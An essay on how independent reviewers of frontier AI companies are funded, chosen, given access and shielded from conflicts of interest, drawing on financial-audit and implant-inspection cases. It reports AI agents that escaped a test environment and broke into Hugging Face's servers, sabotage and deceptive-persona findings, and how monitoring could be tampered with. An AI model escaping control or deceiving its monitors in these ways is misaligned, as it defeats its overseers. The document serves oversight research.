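Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for plants in the new system than for plants that had hired them directly. The reform therefore worked at least partly by changing how the same people behaved, rather than by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

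Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because the auditors in the new system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks together. The accuracy payments came later, but their effect can't be isolated either, because all of those auditors got them at once, after a year of being checked. The reform reduced what auditors lost by reporting honestly and raised the chance that false reports would be exposed, and either could have accounted for most of the effect. An AI company that adopted central payment without back-checks would be trying something the experiment did not test.

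Back-checking is also easier for pollution, because a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. A second AI reviewer can rerun a test of a model, but has no comparable way to check a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely.

### Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for about 16 years. In 2000 it earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen partners discussed Enron's risky accounting and whether to keep the client. According to an internal email about the meeting, fees might eventually reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

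Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen's staff had shredded documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies. Andersen lost almost its entire business over a false pass, yet the risk of that loss did not deter the partners. They may have thought exposure unlikely or persuaded themselves that the accounts were acceptable.

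Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Andersen also let a client's complaint count against its own expert. The share of a reviewer's revenue that comes from one client is therefore a poor guide to the reviewer's independence.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes a senior executive at the company, the firm must wait a year before auditing it again. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. It gave a committee of independent board members the power to hire and oversee the auditor and set its fee, though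 the company still pays that fee.

Consulting fees may not corrupt audits as generally as the Enron case suggests. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees auditors earned for other work and how often they warned that a struggling client might fail. They suggested that fear of lawsuits and reputational damage kept auditors honest. AI reviewers do not yet have a comparable record of lawsuits to fear.

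### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the auditing system before Sarbanes-Oxley. Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Andersen's history suggests judging financial dependence by the people who will do the work, rather than by the whole firm. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty is far smaller than Accenture, its parent, and a contract of that size could matter a great deal to Faculty's managers.

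Accenture also makes money from Claude, the product it will evaluate. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what TechInformed quotes as the tool's largest deployment. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would hurt its parent's business of installing Claude for clients, even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

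There are two reasons to think the conflict is less serious. Accenture does not depend on one developer, since it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It also has a reason to look for defects, because it would suffer if a model it installed failed its clients. But that incentive applies mainly to failures that clients would notice, such as leaked data or broken software. It gives Accenture much less reason to examine closely whether a model could deceive Anthropic's own researchers or help someone make a weapon.

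On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail that condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole could probably pass the part about financial dependence, but Faculty might not.

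Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, said that the work was urgent but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources." It had already proposed this in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet. Paying directly is a reasonable way to begin, since the alternative might be no review. But the longer the arrangement lasts, the more Accenture staff will have jobs that depend on it.

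### METR's donors and free tokens

METR has avoided most of these problems by refusing AI companies' money. It also turns down donations made or directed by employees of leading developers. In September, when Anthropic was discussing embedded evaluation with METR, the plan was for METR to use its own funds. METR can afford to do this, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

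METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. SE Gyges argues that this is a form of payment, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell and METR's would be worth millions of dollars. The argument is partly right. Giving METR free use of a model to test it is more like giving an accountant access to the books than paying a fee. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and if a developer cut off the supply, it would have to buy tokens for that work or do less research. METR could reduce this financial dependence at modest cost by paying for all tokens that it does not use in an evaluation.

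A more complicated dispute concerns METR's donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the research center from which METR split off in 2023. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving funds at RAND, a research institute. Coefficient Giving's main backers, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim, which Protos had not checked, that these ties make METR's favorable reviews suspect. It also cites a Forbes estimate that the couple had given a nonprofit vehicle a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, potentially worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares.

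The link is real but much weaker than a direct fee. If a harsh METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the charitable stake might lose around $70 million. METR would lose nothing unless a donor chose to punish it, and it has many other donors. The stronger concern is that a few like-minded funders support much of the field, so a reviewer who offends them may have trouble finding other work there.

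### Access, jobs, friends and beliefs

A nonprofit reviewer can depend on access as much as a consultant depends on fees. METR can assess unreleased models only if their developers choose to give it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may implicitly pressure reviewers to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

METR has described that pressure in unusual detail. In early 2026 it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially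 relevant to the conclusions.

METR stands by its findings, and leaving out a poorly supported claim can be good practice. It is unclear, though, whether METR would also have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a company. The lack of comparisons between companies is a clearer loss for readers, because a government or a customer would want to know which company was doing worst. METR's funding meant it had no fee to lose, but the companies could still deny it access.

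Reviewers' past and future jobs can also give them a stake in the companies they review. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Former employees know where to look, and once they have sold their shares they no longer have a stake in their old employer. The prospect of a future job at a reviewed company may be a bigger problem. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left to join companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings in the months before they moved.

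The prospect of a better job can also make people stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later moved to private practice had tended to win tougher results against companies, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. The analysts may have acted differently because they joined the companies they were judging, while the lawyers were impressing law firms. It would therefore make sense to ban reviewers from joining a company they recently reviewed, but not from working elsewhere in the industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions.

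*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, has worked at OpenAI, at a university center and at a charity that funds AI safety. A METR board member was an adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies, their investors' charities and environmental inspectors were this closely linked. He does not show that any connection changed a finding, but he argues that the public's trust matters too. METR's own policy similarly tests whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less, but METR makes that judgment itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be more convincing.

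Ordinary friendships are hard to regulate, but there is evidence that even fairly distant ties matter. *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) found that Chinese auditors were more likely to give a favorable opinion when they had attended the same university as the client's executives. Those clients were also more likely to have to revise their profits downward later. Some of the social ties METR has disclosed are probably closer than having attended the same university.

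Reviewers' beliefs about AI can also bias their judgment. Many reviewers joined the field because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and their donors often agree. These reviewers may be too ready to believe that a model is dangerous, but also too ready to trust a developer that shares their fears and employs their friends. These biases need not cancel out, because they affect different questions. A review could exaggerate what a model can do and still be too generous about the company's plans for controlling it. Reviewers who doubt that AI poses such risks would help with the first problem, and reviewers with no ties to the developer would help with the second.

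### Comparing the remedies

No single reform removes every stake, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Payment by the company under review | The company's choice of reviewer | Someone has to run the fund and set fees |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's power to pick a lenient reviewer | Friendships, future jobs, other business | Some reviewers will suit the task less well |
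| Government fees | The company's control over payment | Political pressure | New laws and slower hiring |
| Rotation | Long-term fees and growing familiarity | The hope of work elsewhere in the industry | Each new reviewer has to learn the systems |
| Ban on other business | Income from consulting and sales | The review fee itself | Many large firms will not take part |

Pooled funds are attractive because they cost developers little. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund that the leading companies would pay for, initially through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But if the companies also ran the fund, a reviewer who upset one of them might worry about upsetting them all. The fund would therefore need managers whom the companies could not appoint or dismiss.

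Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Two of them are from the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a system, and others work for several organizations that review AI companies. They do not recommend any particular model, because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurance also has a weakness with the disasters that safety frameworks are mainly about, which could cost far more than a policy's limit. An insurer's losses stop at that limit, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times the limit or a thousand times.

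Neither form of payment stops a company from choosing a lenient reviewer. NDTV reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. Suppose ten honest reviewers differ in strictness, and only three would pass a particular report. A reviewer picked at random has a 30% chance of passing it. If the company knows the reviewers' views and makes the choice, the chance is close to 100%. Random assignment fixes this, but AI reviewers are specialists, and a biologist would be the wrong person to examine an argument about deceptive models. A third party could keep a list of qualified reviewers for each subject and choose at random from that list. Until a third party does this, a company could at least take the choice away from its executives, as Sarbanes-Oxley did for financial auditors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could select the reviewers and decide whether to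 dismiss them.

Funding a regulator through fees on the companies it oversees works well when those companies cannot switch regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget this way, and reactor operators cannot switch to another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings banks paid fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision but could change regulators by changing their legal form. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee report, found that one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. The subcommittee criticized the office for being too lenient with the bank before it failed, and Congress abolished the office. If AI companies could choose among several government-approved reviewers, those reviewers might also be too lenient in order to keep their fees.

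Rotation reduces the future fees that a reviewer can lose. In the final year of a nonrenewable term, the $10 million in the earlier example falls to almost nothing. But rotation is expensive. In 2003, the largest accounting firms told the US General Accounting Office that the first year of a new audit would cost more than 20% extra because auditors need time to learn about the client. The cost could be higher in AI, where Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialize in testing the most advanced systems for safety. Replacing only the individuals who lead a review would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole organization.

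A ban on reviewers doing other business with the developer is the simplest rule to check, since contracts are easier to find than personal ties. Illinois has already banned some financial interests. A ban would probably exclude Accenture and other consulting firms that sell AI systems, which are among the few organizations that could quickly hire hundreds of evaluators. That is a serious drawback if the alternative is a very small number of nonprofits. A compromise would be to let such firms run tests while an organization with no other business with the developer interprets the results.

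The most promising arrangement for AI is close to the one in Gujarat. A fund that developers do not control would pay the reviewer, who would be assigned from a list of specialists, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests. Proposals for AI most often leave out the second team, which would also catch some of the unintentional bias that changes in payment cannot prevent.

### Whether anyone competent has no stake

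A common objection is that these standards would disqualify everyone worth hiring. People who understand the most advanced models have usually worked for the companies that build them, or know people who work there. An expert with no connection to the field, no opinion about AI risk and no interest in future work may not exist.

The objection is correct about perfect independence, but it does not justify accepting every conflict. A friend at the company, a consulting contract and a large shareholding are all conflicts of interest, but they differ greatly in size, and the last two are fairly easy to avoid. Experts are also scarce partly because no one has spent much on training them. That scarcity was a better excuse when METR was a small new charity than it is now, when Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend a billion dollars.

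Medicine has found a way to use experts without giving them the final decision. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, the Institute of Medicine (2011) recommended that people with conflicts of interest make up only a minority of the panels that write treatment guidelines and never lead them. In a safety review, former developers could similarly explain how a monitoring system works and where it is likely to fail. A panel that included statisticians, accident investigators and auditors from other industries could then decide whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion. The panel would miss some technical points, but it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the company.

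The Gujarat auditors are a further reason to doubt the objection. The same auditors who had reported false numbers for years became far more truthful once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them and someone else checked their work, even though they still had businesses to run.

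## What the reviewer must be allowed to see

Unlike the technicians who rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat, a reviewer of an AI company has to get most of the evidence from the company itself. So even a reviewer with no stake in the result can check only the claims this evidence covers.

### Layers of access

Public documents are enough to compare a company's thresholds with its competitors', or to notice that a promised risk report never appeared. They are much less useful for checking a report's results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, and that readers usually can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

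The next layer is the deployed model, the version that customers use. Anyone with an account can ask it for help with a dangerous task, and if it helps even once, that disproves any claim that the safeguards always work. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer. The result can also go out of date quickly, since a company can loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool without changing the model.

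A reviewer needs access to the model without safeguards to tell whether it is unable to answer a question or is refusing to. This means turning the filters off and preferably using a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. Suppose that this version answers 70 of 100 hazardous laboratory questions correctly, and the deployed version answers two. The model then has much of the knowledge, and the safeguards withhold nearly all of it. If both versions answer five, the safeguards made no measurable difference on these questions. A reviewer needs this kind of access to test Anthropic's claim that none of its models can substitute for a scarce weapons specialist. However, this access would not have revealed the missing filters on the contractor chats, because a test copy of a model does not show how the company has set up its other systems.

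Claims about sabotage and automated research depend heavily on unreleased models, which a company may use internally long before it sells them. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, also help a reviewer find out when a worrying behavior first appeared. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI will give Apollo Research "selected" unreleased models and checkpoints. A reviewer who tests only the models a company selects cannot rule out a more dangerous one among the rest.

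A reviewer who sees internal reports can compare what a company published with what its staff wrote for each other. For its review of Anthropic's trial risk report in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But internal reports give the staff's interpretation of the results, so a reviewer needs the raw results to find scoring mistakes.

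Raw records matter even more after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents running on its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to The Decoder, METR later argued that investigators of such incidents need complete transcripts, the ability to rerun the models involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behavior. Without that search, a reviewer could describe what the agents did but would struggle to determine whether training had encouraged it.

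Staff interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as why a manager approved an exception or whether a team ran a test twice and recorded only the second result. They are the best way to learn how far daily practice departs from written policy. But staff can misremember, and the company may influence whom the reviewer meets. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and Transluce can talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

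The deepest layer is standing access like an employee's. A reviewer who is present for months can follow decisions as people make them and ask questions that nobody planned for. Standing access suits claims about a whole period, such as that the filters ran all year. It gives the reviewer more chances to notice a problem but doesn't guarantee that they will, since Anthropic's own staff took eleven months to notice the missing filters. It also doesn't reliably expose deliberate concealment, because a company can hide a project from a reviewer just as it can from most employees.

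### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks with one system, including versions without filters, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
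| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months of work with a partial view inside the models, samples of logs, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Years of work with full access to every model and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
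| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New methods of cheating; hardware that someone compromised before delivery |

For advanced AI in general, the January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum, and it recommends that the leading developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. It does not recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone yet, because neither was feasible when it was published. It estimates that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

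Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These figures are small beside the $1 billion that Anthropic plans to spend with Accenture, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers.

The levels are useful mainly because they require auditors to state what they took on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. But the labels describe intended confidence. Nobody has yet hidden known faults in an AI company and counted how many an audit at each level finds, so "high assurance" has no measured error rate.

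### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR was the only organization in it at the time of the announcement.

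METR's six staff members received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This permission is important because it lets employees answer questions without asking a manager each time.

The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, meaning how the company designs its models. Each has an ordinary business reason, but each could also hide something relevant to safety:

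- Without customer data, METR has to rely on Anthropic's account of how customers misuse the models and how often the filters fail to stop them.
- If lawyers lead the investigation of an incident, privilege may cover some of the most candid discussions of what went wrong.
- Architecture can affect whether people are able to read a model's reasoning, on which many safety claims depend.

METR could reduce the first problem by asking Anthropic to run an analysis that METR designed and return only the totals, but METR would still have to trust Anthropic to run it correctly.

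The arrangement seems closest to AAL-2. METR's daily access to staff and tools exceeds the minimum for that level, but AAL-3 would require full access to the models and the authority to examine anything, which the architecture exclusion rules out. OpenAI's arrangements are weaker. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but in November the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, but interviews with people chosen by OpenAI are a poor basis for checking how the company works in practice.

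The companies' main worry about embedded reviewers is leaks. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable when the same few organizations review several competitors. METR's response is a set of internal rules that sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. Brundage and colleagues add methods from company mergers, where a "clean team" sees a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions where it could use them.

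Two other precautions under discussion would do more damage to the review. The first would have company employees observe the embedded team as it works, which would make it very hard for anyone to speak to a reviewer in confidence. The second would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if the rule covered only individuals, because METR could send different people to each company, but a rule covering whole organizations would leave most developers without an experienced reviewer and make it harder to compare developers.

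Embedded reviewers may also come to share their hosts' perspective, or soften their reports to keep their access. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

Infobae notes that Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. The comparison is less reassuring than Anthropic may have intended. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to study its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks, and one person he interviewed had noticed the problem within three weeks of starting the job. Those examiners had legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic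 by invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw. One precaution would be for some METR staff to stay outside the company and judge the evidence that the embedded team collects, since they would not have to work alongside Anthropic's employees.

The third objection is that six people are too few. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He wants the number of reviewers to grow as the models become more capable.

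AI tools can help with the reading, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests caution. METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgment and reliability. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents were often misled by the reasoning of the models under investigation. A small team can instead read a random sample carefully.

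### Why 299 random records can be enough

Suppose that a fault appears in 1% of a company's records. A record drawn at random then has a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* such records are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs that number to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The reviewer must therefore draw 299 records. At five minutes each, one person could read them in about 25 hours. The required sample size is almost the same whether the company has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million, so a small team can learn a lot about common faults even at a very large company.

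Rarer faults require much larger samples. Finding a fault that occurs in one record in 1,000 takes a sample of 2,995 records, and finding one that occurs in one in 10,000 takes 29,956. The reviewer also has to recognize the fault. If a careful reader would notice it only half the time, a fault in 1% of records is as hard to find as an obvious one in 0.5%, and the sample has to grow to 598 records. For the rare events that could lead to a catastrophe, reviewers will usually do better to search for particular warning signs, then use random samples to estimate what the search missed.

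The calculation works only if every record has the same chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 transcripts contain the fault, and the company gives the reviewer 20,000 that don't. The reviewer could read all 20,000 without finding the fault. This can happen without dishonesty, because an employee might leave out the transcripts that triggered a security alert because they look sensitive, and those might be the ones with the fault.

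Limits on scope also restrict what a reviewer can conclude. OpenAI restricted the Hugging Face investigation to the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking into systems for two months, so even a perfect sample would have supported conclusions only about that week. The researchers' planned two days at the company became six, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They noticed the gaps because they knew roughly what the data should contain, but a reviewer given a neat selection of transcripts from an unfamiliar system might miss them.

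In a sound procedure, the company would fix a complete list of the records before it knows which ones the reviewer will take. The reviewer would then generate the random numbers and collect the matching records directly from the company's systems. The list also needs checking. A list based on Anthropic's February risk report, which overlooked the contractors' platforms, would have left out every unfiltered chat, so no sample from it could have found the problem.

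### What the implant inspectors missed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hid a dangerous practice from its inspectors for years. It filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone gel instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required an approved organization to certify the company's quality system, and from 1997 PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

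The French health regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had them. TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too, but the certifier had never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. PIP had prepared its quality documents for inspectors, but it needed accurate invoices to run its business, so those were harder to falsify.

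The courts disagreed about how much TÜV Rheinland should have done. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Schmitt's case that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, though in 2020 it accepted in another case that a certifier could be liable to patients. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

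A duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem offers weak protection if routine inspections are unlikely to find that evidence. The European Union has since changed its medical device rules to require certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test product samples.

An AI company's nearest equivalent of the silicone invoices may be its records of computing power. If a company reports three large training runs in a year but its chips did enough work for five, a reviewer should ask what the rest of the computing was for. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting for the higher assurance levels, though they warn that it is technically difficult. They also recommend that auditors draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would stop companies from protecting their ratings simply by withholding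 damaging records.

In 2013, a French court convicted Mas and four other PIP managers, so several people inside the company had known what the inspectors did not. The inspectors could have learned more from a confidential conversation with one of these managers than from all eight inspections.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees will speak frankly to reviewers only if they believe it is safe. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He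 denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had access because of earlier work and had tried to have it disconnected. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote in a joint letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni had also removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the letter.

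OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," including a serious breach that the letter did not mention. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publicly describe the additional breach, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that it did not give more specific reasons for the firings.

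The public evidence is not enough to decide who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons to keep the details private. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. An employee who read both accounts would still not know what they could safely tell a reviewer. Even if OpenAI's policies were clear, as it says, two people whose jobs involved working with outsiders misunderstood or ignored them, and less experienced colleagues may well decide to say nothing.

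Protected contact would need written rules that employees can read before they talk to anyone. Anthropic's rule for METR, which allows everything except a few named categories, is easier to follow than a general warning about sensitive information. The reviewer should pick interviewees from a full staff list, meet them without a manager or company lawyer present, and keep their names out of the notes the company sees. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, according to NDTV, and a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers calls for protection from retaliation.

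Promises of confidentiality won't help somebody like Korbak, whose contact with METR was part of his job and known to everyone involved. The company could agree not to dismiss such a contact until someone outside management, such as an independent board member, has seen the evidence and the employee has received the reasons in writing. It could still immediately suspend a suspected leaker's access to its systems. The reviewer should also be free to report that a contact lost their job during the review, so that readers can take it into account.

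California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the government or to people with authority inside the company. An outside reviewer such as METR, a private nonprofit, is neither, so an employee who takes the same concern to it may have to depend on the company's goodwill.

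## How a reviewer tests a company's safety claims

Once a reviewer has access, they have to decide which of the company's claims to test, what would count against each one, and whether the evidence is good enough.

### Breaking the argument into claims

The reviewer and the company first agree on which models, dates and dangers the review covers, and the reviewer writes down what would count as a failure before seeing the results. The dates can make a large difference. For example, METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report cover the models that existed on July 15, and by October Anthropic had finished training two more.

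Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardized claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, gives an example. Anthropic argued that its tests had found no sign of dangerous goals, but it never said even roughly how much bad behavior would have indicated such goals, so a reviewer could not tell what result would count against the claim.

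The reviewer then breaks the company's argument into separate claims. Anthropic did some of this work in its August report, which presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. The third is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behavior and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four smaller claims support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. In each of the four, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

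Four moderate reasons to believe a model is aligned can together make a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose each reason cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If they are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81. If all four depend on the assumption that testing would expose a misaligned model, the real reduction could be close to a factor of three. The reviewer therefore has to check which assumptions the reasons share, as well as whether each reason is true.

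Next, the reviewer traces each claim to its evidence and asks for whatever is missing. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what had happened to a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. These questions came from unredacted documents and the checklist answers, so someone with only the public report would probably not have known to ask them.

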